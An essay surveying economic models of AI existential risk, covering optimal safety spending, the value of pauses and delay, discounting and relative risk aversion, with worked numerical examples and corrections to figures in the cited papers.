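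The share of published runs in which optimal spending is zero depends a good deal on the upper ends of the input ranges. If the mitigable fraction ran from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1, that share would rise from 33% to about 47%. Halving the top of the risk range would have the same effect. Jones cites no evidence for the ranges of φ and ξ, and his July 2025 slides list the effectiveness of mitigation spending among the open questions.

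The results of drawing an input uniformly depend on the scale used to measure it, so a uniform range is not a neutral way to express ignorance. Effectiveness can also be expressed as the number of years' GDP it would take to halve the mitigable risk. On that scale, the top of Jones's range is 0.15 years and the break-even value is 4.1 years. Suppose a modeller with the same information as Jones drew that number uniformly from 0.15 to 10. With the other inputs at baseline, 60% of the draws would give a budget below 1% of GDP, compared with 16% when Jones draws ξ uniformly.

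The risk has the same problem, and people do disagree about it by orders of magnitude. Jones's uniform range from 0% to 2% puts only 5% of its weight on risks below 0.1%. Someone who can't say whether the risk is closer to 0.01% or 2% might prefer to give each doubling between those values the same weight. That would put 61% of the draws below the break-even risk of 0.26%, compared with 13% under Jones's range.

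Using the 65% as evidence requires defending Jones's ranges, and almost no evidence supports the ranges for φ and ξ. That does not make his ranges worse than the alternatives, and they may well be too pessimistic about effectiveness.

### One budget for an uncertain world

Even if the ranges accurately describe what someone believes, the average of 8.1% isn't the amount they should spend.

Climate economists ran into this problem earlier. *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* (Lemoine and Rudik, 2017) objects that the policymaker in a Monte Carlo analysis is never uncertain. In each run, the policymaker knows the true value of every input and picks the best policy for those values. Only the modeller doesn't know which run is the real one, whereas a government has to choose a single budget before it learns the true values.

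Two examples using Jones's published equation show how far apart the two answers can be. Both assume that the world either matches Jones's baseline, where the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8%, or has no mitigable risk, where the best share is zero.

| Chance of the baseline world | Average of the two optimal shares | Best single share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 0% |

The best single share depends on the benefit of spending multiplied by the chance that there is a benefit. At a 50% chance, the first dollar returns half of $4.23, or $2.12, and solving the equation with that number gives a share of 8.3%. At 10%, the first dollar returns 42 cents, so the best share is zero. The average of the best shares across possible worlds is still positive, because a budget can't go below zero. The money would be wasted in nine worlds out of ten, but each of those counts as zero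 in the average, however poor an investment safety spending is there.

The average of the optimal shares can be lower or higher than the best single share, and both happen in Jones's own exercise. With his ranges and the published equation, the single share that gives the highest expected well-being is about 10.5% of GDP, while the optimal shares average 8.1%. When every year's cost is counted, the optimal shares average about 0.5%, but the best single share is zero because the first dollar returns only about 50 cents in expectation.

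Using a standard model of the climate and the economy, Crost and Traeger (2013) found in *Optimal climate policy* that the mistake of averaging optimal policies can make uncertainty seem to justify a stricter policy when it justifies a looser one, or the reverse. The averages can also be inconsistent with each other, with larger cuts in emissions but less spending on making them.

Lemoine and Rudik still see a use for Monte Carlo runs in testing how sensitive a model is to its assumptions. On that reading, Jones's exercise shows that the result depends heavily on the inputs. A modeller can also use random draws properly by searching for the one policy that does best on average across all of them. This method produces the 10.5% and the zero above.

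### Starting small and adjusting

As Lashkari suggests, a government can also revise its budget as it learns. A small change to the last example shows how this would affect Jones's answer.

With an even chance of being in the baseline world and no prospect of learning whether it is, the government should spend 8.3% of GDP a year from the start. If it will find out after two years, it should spend nothing until then. If the danger turns out to be real, it then spends 18.6% a year for the remaining eight years and ends up with nearly as much safety as if it had known all along. Spending before the answer arrives would be worthwhile only if the answer took more than about six years.

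Waiting looks this good in Jones's model only because late spending works as well as early spending. Waiting is much worse in Gan's model, where safety knowledge accumulates. There, a constant safety share paid for by customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A schedule that costs customers the same, but starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and then tapers off, lowers it to 51%.

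Work on charitable funding also favours spending early over waiting until the danger is clearer. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated the best spending schedule for funders who want advanced AI to go well. They tentatively concluded that these funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. These are shares of a charitable endowment, so they can't be compared with shares of GDP.

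In climate models, uncertainty does not always justify a slow start. *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning* (Jensen and Traeger, 2013) models a policymaker who learns over time how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Uncertainty about that response raises the optimal carbon tax today by about 25%.

Society can also be cautious about how fast it adopts AI, instead of how much it spends on reducing the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about a new technology's risks. Jones takes the pace of AI as given, so his planner can't slow adoption to learn more.

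Information about the risk can be very valuable even when safety spending is not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the unmitigated risk is 10%, and otherwise there is no risk. The expected risk is 1%, the same as Jones's baseline, and the best fixed budget is zero once every year's cost is counted. But a government that knew the risk was 10% would spend 15.8% of GDP a year, and the benefits would far exceed the cost. Finding out at the start which case is true would therefore be worth about $12,000 per American, or roughly $4 trillion in total. No study would be certain to settle the question, but one with a 1% chance of doing so would be worth about $40 billion.

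*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates the value of evidence about how effective safety research is. In its model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than a year, without knowing how productive safety research is. If the regulator knows only that productivity is at least 69% of the model's central value, keeping both promises reduces the value of customers' AI services by 13% over five years. If it knows that productivity is at least the central value, the reduction is 4.1%. If productivity might be as low as half the central value, no rule can guarantee both promises. The central value is again fitted to forecasters' judgements.

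The best way to divide a fixed safety budget seems to depend less on such evidence. In the compute-allocation model, Gan compares a regulator who must commit to one constant rule with one who knows which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make AI more capable, committing without that knowledge adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. In the other three it can add far more, up to 5.9 points at the main budget when customers can use all the computing power freed by finishing the safety work. But Gan's regulator starts with a cap on what customers may lose, and Jones is trying to calculate the size of that cap.

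## Models in which AI brings growth as well as danger

Jones's 2025 calculation assumes AI will arrive whatever the planner does, so spending is the only protection against it. A planner who could refuse the technology could also stay safe that way, but would lose whatever growth and medical progress AI would have brought. Delaying AI would give up some of those benefits for more time to make it safe.

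### How much risk 10% growth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs growth against extinction in two models. In the first, consumption grows by 10% for each year that society runs an advanced AI, and each of those years carries the same chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones sets that value at six for the average American today, by dividing $250,000 by consumption of about $40,000. (The ratio in the 2025 paper is 4.5.) With growth of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, the planner should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

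How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion (θ). When θ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being and the value of life rises slowly.

| θ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

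The well-known 33% figure depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should run the AI only until a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of θ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

His second model doesn't need an annual risk. Society decides once, the AI either kills everyone immediately or doesn't, and the model gives the largest risk worth taking. With θ = 2, today's consumption set to 1 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, well-being in any year is 7 − 1/c. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, of which half is for ordinary mortality. If consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, total well-being is

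7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

With AI and 10% growth, it is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, which means the risk must be below 4.9%. The table gives this cutoff for other assumptions.

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
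| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's August 2025 slides give the cutoff as 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for a θ of 2 or 3. "2% or less" is right for θ = 3 but too low for θ = 2. The 2025 paper's lower value of life would raise the θ = 2 cutoff a little further, to about 6%.

### Why a ceiling on well-being decides the answer

With θ = 2, well-being cannot exceed 7 units a year, however rich people become, and the average American is already at 6. Ordinary growth of 2% a year delivers 325 of the 350 units that infinite wealth would bring. AI can add at most 25 more, so even a *singularity*, in which consumption becomes infinite at once, isn't worth a 10% chance of extinction. Log utility (θ = 1) has no ceiling, and if θ is 1 or less, the planner should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

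Most macroeconomists use a θ above 1, which puts a ceiling on well-being. But against the 2025 paper, Lashkari cites studies of how the value of life rises with income, and these imply a θ below 1, and so no ceiling. Neither kind of evidence settles the matter, because both come from people whose incomes differ by fairly modest amounts, whereas a century of 10% growth would make people more than ten thousand times richer.

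The ceiling might also rise, because new products may improve the best life that money can buy. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy medicines or electronics that nobody had invented. Tom Houlden (2024) attributes this argument to the economist Philip Trammell in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that explains and extends Jones's work for effective altruists. If AI raised the ceiling by only 10%, from 7 to 7.7, the θ = 2 cutoff would rise from 4.9% to about 14%.

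### Longer lives

Health benefits raise the acceptable level of existential risk far more than wealth does. In Jones's model, cutting mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and raises the existential-risk cutoff at θ = 3 from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra consumption can raise utility only up to a limit, which doesn't apply to extra years of life. Dying from AI is also no worse for the person who dies than dying from cancer, so a technology that prevents enough cancer deaths can make up for some risk of death from AI.

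Smaller or later health gains also raise the cutoff. Cutting mortality by a tenth, which would raise life expectancy to 111 years, lifts the θ = 3 cutoff to 6.8%. If mortality did not halve until twenty years after the launch, because new treatments take time to develop and test, the cutoff would be about 20%.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the risk worth accepting. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the cutoff for a singularity without health gains falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at θ = 2, because more is at stake. If the singularity also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%. He holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, which a planner who barely discounts the future values enormously. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's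 lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. The 91% therefore depends heavily on endless population growth, but the cutoff can be large without it.

### What refusal does to the case for spending

The more growth AI is expected to bring, the more risk the planner will accept, and the more the planner will pay to remove that risk. In the θ = 2 example, a planner who must go ahead with AI despite a 1% risk would give up as much as 29% of consumption every year, forever, to make it safe. With the same 1% risk but only 2% growth, the figure would be 11.5%. It is higher with AI because richer people miss each dollar less and have more to lose if they die.

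A planner who could refuse AI would give up at most two-thirds of consumption forever to make it safe, even if the existential risk were 50%. Giving up that much for safe AI and 10% growth would leave the planner no better off than having no AI and 2% growth.

Refusing AI can also remove the reason to spend on safety. With every year's cost counted, Jones's 2025 equation justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year against an unmitigated risk of 10%, which lowers the risk to 6.7%. But a planner with θ = 2 would accept a risk of at most 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth, and so would reject AI and spend nothing on safety. If AI also halved mortality, the planner would accept a risk of up to 29%, so it would be better to proceed and pay for safety.

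A government can refuse AI only on behalf of the companies it controls. If others will build AI anyway, the 2025 set-up is closer to its situation, and how much its safety spending can reduce the risk matters more than what it would choose if it were planning for the whole world.

### Pausing, and growing without AI

In Jones's first model, growth stops when the AI is switched off, which makes switching it off look worse than it is. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over time. With nearly log utility, 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the planner now runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. With a θ of 2 or 3, the planner doesn't run it at all.

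Houlden also lets the planner pause AI development first. In one exercise, AI would bring 30% growth, and waiting six months lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. Reported effects on total well-being range from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause raises well-being only when diminishing returns are weak and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

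In another exercise, the planner chooses how long to pause while safety research steadily lowers the risk. If the risk falls by about 10% a year, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. The original post found that pausing was worthwhile only with weakly diminishing returns or a low discount rate. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction because the original code had stopped at local optima. The new code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

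In the bounded case, solving the corrected problem with θ = 2, a 2% discount rate and the 10% annual fall in risk gives a best pause of about 14 years, which raises well-being by about 1%. Even a one-year pause is slightly better than none, so the reported losses from a six-month pause may also be wrong. But as Houlden says, waiting alone is unlikely to make AI safer. The pause has to come with investment in safety, which the model leaves out.

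### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious answer than Jones. Their title uses a popular shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They break that probability into four steps:

- AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people (p₁).
- It takes over the important decisions (p₂).
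- Its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃).
- If its goals are good at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change (p₄).

The total probability is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, which is about 19% if all four probabilities are 50%. Different beliefs can give the same total, for example that such AI is certain to arrive but will probably stay under human control. Growiec and Prettner say that their own values are only illustrations, and that nobody appears to have asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

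In their model, an AI takeover brings both the rapid growth and the danger. Without one, slow human decisions hold the economy back, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, in line with history. After a takeover, machines do the thinking as well as the physical work. Society can keep adding machines, so output grows as fast as computing power and robots accumulate. They consider growth of 20% to 30% a year plausible and test rates from 5% to 40%.

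A planner then compares a future without a takeover to a gamble on one, using the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

With θ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. (One passage mistakenly gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and its discussion of the results both give 0.28%.) If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts it only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. The two thresholds match because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 has 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

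The planner accepts a higher risk, up to 1.2%, if AI's goals would go wrong only after fifty years. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, as in one scenario, the planner never accepts AI in the baseline.

### What one dollar a year does to the result

The 0.28% depends heavily on the model's unit of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's utility function sets well-being to zero when consumption equals 1, so the choice of unit affects how much better life is than death. They describe that level as the minimum for subsistence. But their published cutoffs imply that consumption today is about 47,000, which looks like dollars per person. If so, life in the model becomes worth living at $1 a year.

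At θ = 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, or $250,000. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept a risk of about 16%.

| θ | Cutoff as published | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
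| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

θ still matters a great deal in the last column, but the near-total refusal of risk has gone. The conclusion that society should turn down such AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore rests on a value of life far above anything in the studies of wages or safety purchases. The same change would let the planner accept certain extinction 63 years after the takeover instead of 196. Many people would find that monstrous, and it is a good reason to distrust a 3% discount rate for questions like this one.

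The discount rate otherwise has less influence than θ or the unit of consumption. At θ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the published cutoff is 0.22% with a 1% discount rate and 0.28% with a 5% rate. It falls to 0.08% only when the discount rate is as low as 0.2%. With Jones's value of life, the cutoffs at discount rates of 0.2%, 1% and 5% are 4%, 12% and 16%.

The comparison also depends on how much AI could raise growth without taking over. Growiec and Prettner say that powerful AI under human control would speed up growth somewhat, but they assume only the historical rate of 1.75% if there is no takeover. If people could keep control and still have 5% growth, the 16% cutoff would drop to about 10%, because a takeover would add less growth.

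### Paying 10% of consumption for ever

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what a planner would pay to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI. They report these figures only for log utility, which they regard as conservative. The table uses 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

| Danger removed | Most worth paying, as a share of consumption every year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
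| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 94% |
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, plus a 1% chance after 50 years | 25% |

For the two 1% risks, the share falls to about 12% under the growth and discount rates least favourable to paying. This is why they state that society would pay at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid even small risks. The unit of consumption makes little difference because log utility changes slowly. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the 25% share becomes 20%.

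The choice of unit makes a very large difference once θ is above 1. Growiec and Prettner say that the planner would then give up almost all consumption. With their unit and θ = 1.5, removing a 1% immediate risk is indeed worth 99.5% of consumption, but with Jones's value of life it is worth 34%.

None of these percentages is a recommended budget. Growiec and Prettner's 10% is a willingness to pay for complete safety and, unlike Jones's 2025 optimum, does not account for how much the spending would reduce risk. In their main case, eliminating the two 1% risks would be worth about 25% of consumption a year, but a programme that removed only a tenth of them would be worth about 3%.

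The payments also last forever, whereas those in Jones's model stop after ten years. At a 3% discount rate, giving up 25% of consumption permanently reduces well-being as much as giving up 67% for a decade. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society is colossally underinvesting in AI safety. That may be true, but their model can't show it without an estimate of how much safety the money would buy.

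### What delay costs

Refusing AI is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people already die every day of other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. If AI far more capable than people could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the average person's remaining life expectancy would rise from about 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40.

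If AI added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Discounting the future at 3% a year also lowers the limit, because years of life that are centuries away then count for little. Even with the full 1,400 years, it falls from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once, so a calculation that only adds up expected years leaves out part of what people want.

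Most of the paper concerns when to launch rather than whether to. When safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually under ten years. The longest delays are best when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless. In many cases, Bostrom prefers to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the actual system.

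These models overstate the near-term harm of waiting. To get a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is about 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the rate Bostrom assumes. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year and there is no discounting, Bostrom's assumption implies launching once the risk falls to about 19%, while today's death rate implies waiting until it falls to about 6%.

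The table compares these models by how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. The first three rows use Jones's 2024 assumptions, with 10% growth from AI, and the last two use Bostrom's, without discounting. All the rows assume that the initial risk is fairly small.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
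| Faster growth, θ = 2 | 0.2 percentage points |
| Faster growth, log utility | 0.7 points |
| Faster growth and half the mortality, θ = 2 | 0.7 points |
| 1,400-year lives, at today's death rate | 0.7 points |
| 1,400-year lives, if one person in 40 dies each year | 2.4 points |

Someone who accepts the forecasters' judgement, used by Gan, that a year's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40% should want the pause in every row of the table. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can reduce it by one percentage point at most. For that person, a year's delay would roughly offset the lost growth if it removed a fifth of the risk, but it would have to remove 70% to offset the lost chance of very long lives. The case against delay is therefore strongest for people who think the risk is low and the medical benefits are huge and will arrive quickly.

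The case for rushing also depends on whose lives count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom counts only people alive now, and explains in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that this isn't necessarily the view to adopt all things considered, but one part of a fuller view that is worth examining separately. Counting future generations removes much of the reason to hurry, because they would lose everything through extinction and very little through a few years' delay.

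Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AI against the other catastrophes that could strike humanity while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. It would be rational for selfish decision-makers to accept even more risk, which is worrying if a few of them control the launch.

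Bostrom favors a late pause, but in Gan's model of a regulator, a month's pause does the most good at the start of the 18-month takeoff. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, pausing for the first month would lower it to about 72%, or to about 68% if the lab moved its capability research into safety in the meantime. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the existing system is by then dangerous to keep running and little later risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. Bostrom assumes that the finished system can wait in a controlled setting while researchers study it. Gan accepts that a late pause could be better if stronger models make safety research productive enough.

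## Models in which the safety share changes as the economy grows

Jones's 2025 calculation gives a single spending share for a ten-year danger, and the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model gives up the same percentage of consumption every year. Neither shows how the share should change as people grow richer and their technology grows more dangerous. Other growth models do, and in most of them the share keeps rising for centuries.

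### Research that saves lives

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) starts with a "Russian roulette" economy, in which most new ideas make people richer but each round of research carries a small chance of killing them. Research is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of life, which is roughly the test Jones later applied to AI. If θ is 1 or more, the value of life rises faster than consumption, so a rich enough society stops doing research. With a 0.1% annual risk, 2% growth, θ = 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption today, research would stop after about 55 years, when people are three times as rich.

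In his fuller model, research can also make the world safer. Scientists look for ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives, such as drugs and airbags, and workers produce either consumer goods or life-saving goods. If the shares of scientists and workers devoted to saving lives never changed, both kinds of output would grow at the same rate and mortality would fall towards zero.

A planner would change them, however. At each date, the best division of workers satisfies

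consumption workers / life-saving workers = C^(1−θ) / (m × mortality × v)

where C is consumption per person, v is the value of remaining life, and m is the percentage by which mortality falls when life-saving goods per person rise by 1%. Suppose that both kinds of output grow by 1%. The top of the fraction falls by (θ − 1)% and mortality falls by m%, while v hardly changes once people are rich. Workers should therefore move towards saving lives if θ is greater than 1 + m. With θ = 2 and m = 0.3, for example, the ratio falls by about 0.7% for every 1% of growth, and the life-saving share approaches 100%. If θ is below 1 + m, mortality falls so quickly that saving more lives becomes less urgent, and the life-saving share shrinks.

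The same thing happens to research. The returns to inventing life-saving ideas rise as society gets richer, according to NBER's *Research Summary* (2013). This can slow consumption growth sharply, from 4% to 1% a year in an example Jones gives in a 2013 draft of *Life and Growth*. GDP growth does not slow, because GDP includes the life-saving goods. Jones gets this result by assuming that people care only about their own lives.

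### Risk that rises and then falls

In Jones's model, people die one at a time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) applies a similar set-up to extinction, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published a version as a working paper in 2020. In this model, the annual risk rises with total consumption and falls with total output of safety goods. If consumption has the stronger effect, an economy that grows without changing its priorities becomes steadily more dangerous. With moderate parameter values, people become rich enough to move scientists and workers into safety, and the risk rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. If the effect of consumption is too strong, no such shift can prevent catastrophe.

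Philip Trammell later joined the project and the two replaced the model with a simpler one. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, technology itself creates the danger. The hazard rate δ is the probability of catastrophe in a year, given that none has happened yet:

δ = k × A^a × (1 − s)^b

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and s is the share of that potential consumption they give up for safety. Actual consumption C is A(1 − s). The constant k sets the overall level of risk. A 1% rise in technology raises the hazard by a%, and a 1% cut in the share that people consume lowers it by b%. The share s includes output lost to bans on risky technology as well as spending on safety.

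Suppose the planner gives up another 1% of consumption. The loss of well-being is proportional to C × u′(C), which equals C^(1−θ). The gain is proportional to b × δ × v, where v is now the value of civilisation's whole future, discounted. The planner should keep going until the two are equal, which means that

δ = C^(1−θ) / (b × v)

This is the same trade-off as in Jones's 2025 model, but the planner makes it every year. When people are poor, even a small sacrifice for safety would do them more harm than good, so they make none and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the formula applies. If θ is above 1, v approaches a ceiling because well-being has one. Consumption keeps growing, so the hazard has to fall, eventually by (θ − 1)% for every 1% that consumption rises.

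Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough for its sum over all future years to be finite. On the planner's path, that happens only if θ is above 1. At θ = 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. Survival also requires b to be greater than a, because otherwise even putting all the gains from growth into safety would not lower the risk.

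Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with θ = 1.5, 2% growth, a 2% discount rate, a = 1 and b = 2. They set the hazard today at about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. Solving their equations gives this path:

| Years from now | Share given up for safety | Annual risk | Chance of surviving until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.11% | 100% |
| 25 | 0% | 0.18% | 97% |
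| 50 | 27% | 0.16% | 93% |
| 100 | 61% | 0.12% | 86% |
| 200 | 89% | 0.08% | 78% |

The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 65%. After 200 years, people could consume 55 times as much as today but choose to consume only about six times as much.

The best share today is zero, as it is in Jones's baseline once every year's cost is counted. The first dollar spent on safety now returns about 45 cents. A little over 25 years from now it returns a dollar, and within another year the best share passes 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the long wait potentially unappealing and attribute it to the shape of the hazard function, which limits the effect of the first dollars. If those dollars were extremely effective, as on the square-root curve applied to Jones's model, the planner would start spending at once, while the risk was still rising, but the distant future would look the same.

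The start date also depends on growth. Safety becomes worth paying for when technology reaches about 1.7 times today's level. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, that would take about five years instead of 25. Spending would start slightly earlier still, because a richer future is more worth protecting.

The result is much more sensitive to θ. The studies of income and the value of life that Lashkari cites imply a θ between 0.3 and 0.8, and any value in that range makes catastrophe eventually certain. With θ = 0.5 and the other inputs unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year, after which civilisation lasts another 200 years on average. The planner could make the world safer but prefers to consume, because the value of extra consumption falls too slowly.

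### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress often reduces the danger, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose the world has to spend 50 years at an annual risk of 0.1% and then 50 years at 0.2% before better technology makes it safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 14%. If progress is twice as fast, it falls to 7%, and if progress is half as fast, it rises to 26%. A society that stops permanently in the first stage faces a 0.1% risk every year and eventually suffers a catastrophe.

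In the model's numerical example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology would immediately raise the annual risk by about a fifth. But it would also skip ten years of exposure to risk, and the chance of long-run survival would rise from 65% to about 65.7%. Faster growth also helps because people who expect a richer future have more to lose, so they will give up more now to protect it.

The argument depends on all technologies speeding up together, which may not happen with AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on the rest of technology. Speeding up only the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes the related point that favouring safer technologies over dangerous ones for a few years could be quite valuable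 if transformative AI is near.

It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call *state risk*, or from developing it, which they call *transition risk*. If training a new AI system carries a fixed chance of disaster, training the same sequence of systems faster leaves the total risk unchanged. Risk works this way in Jones's Russian roulette economy. If running many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, speed raises the total risk unless safety policy tightens enough to compensate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that policy can do this under quite broad conditions. This result depends on safety measures that cover every experiment at once, such as monitoring waste water for new pathogens, rather than measures each laboratory needs separately, such as protective equipment.

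The revised version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionately with speed. To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose that at 2% growth, cumulative state risk is 15 percentage points and cumulative transition risk is 5 points, and that state risk shrinks and transition risk grows in proportion to speed.

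| Growth rate | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 points | 2.5 points | 32.5 points |
| 2% | 15 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| 3.5% | 8.6 points | 8.8 points | 17.3 points |
| 10% | 3 points | 25 points | 28 points |

Growth somewhat faster than today's would be safest here, but 10% growth would be more dangerous than 2%. 2PM, a business newsletter, goes well beyond this result when it reads the paper as showing that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. The case against permanent stagnation is strong if existing technology is already dangerous, but it doesn't show that an AI boom would be safer than ordinary growth, or that a one-year pause would do harm.

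In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers risk partly because it leads to strict regulation sooner, so they are not arguing against regulation. They acknowledge that bad policy could overturn this result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments currently do far too little.

### If the danger keeps coming back

In Jones's model, an agent who survives a single danger then lives out a normal life. If the danger returns every decade, surviving the present one is worth less. For a selfish agent with 30 years left, a further 1% risk each decade lowers the value of those years by only about 1.5%. Recurring risk matters much more when the calculation includes future generations. With a 1% risk every decade forever, humanity can expect to last only about another thousand years, or roughly a dozen lifetimes, so it is reasonable to count ten future populations in the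 model but not a hundred.

The philosopher David Thorstad turns this into a general objection in *High risk, low reward*. His target is the view that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value because the future could be so long. Suppose that each century is worth v and carries a risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if existential risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

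Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and surviving this century is worth v/r, including the century itself, so the gain is f × v. The risk r cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the expected future. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%.

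Even if the value of each century grows, reducing risk is not astronomically valuable when the risk is high. If value rises with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times that value. A lasting reduction in a high risk is not astronomically valuable either, unless it nearly eliminates the risk. Lowering a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of the value of a century.

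Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high need the time of perils hypothesis, that the danger is high now but will soon drop to a very low level. (Jones's time of perils, T, is only the wait before a single danger arrives.) The table applies Thorstad's formula to a 20% risk per century and gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

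| How long the 20% risk lasts | Value if it then falls to 1% a century | Value if it then falls to 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 2 | 20 |
| Five centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 |
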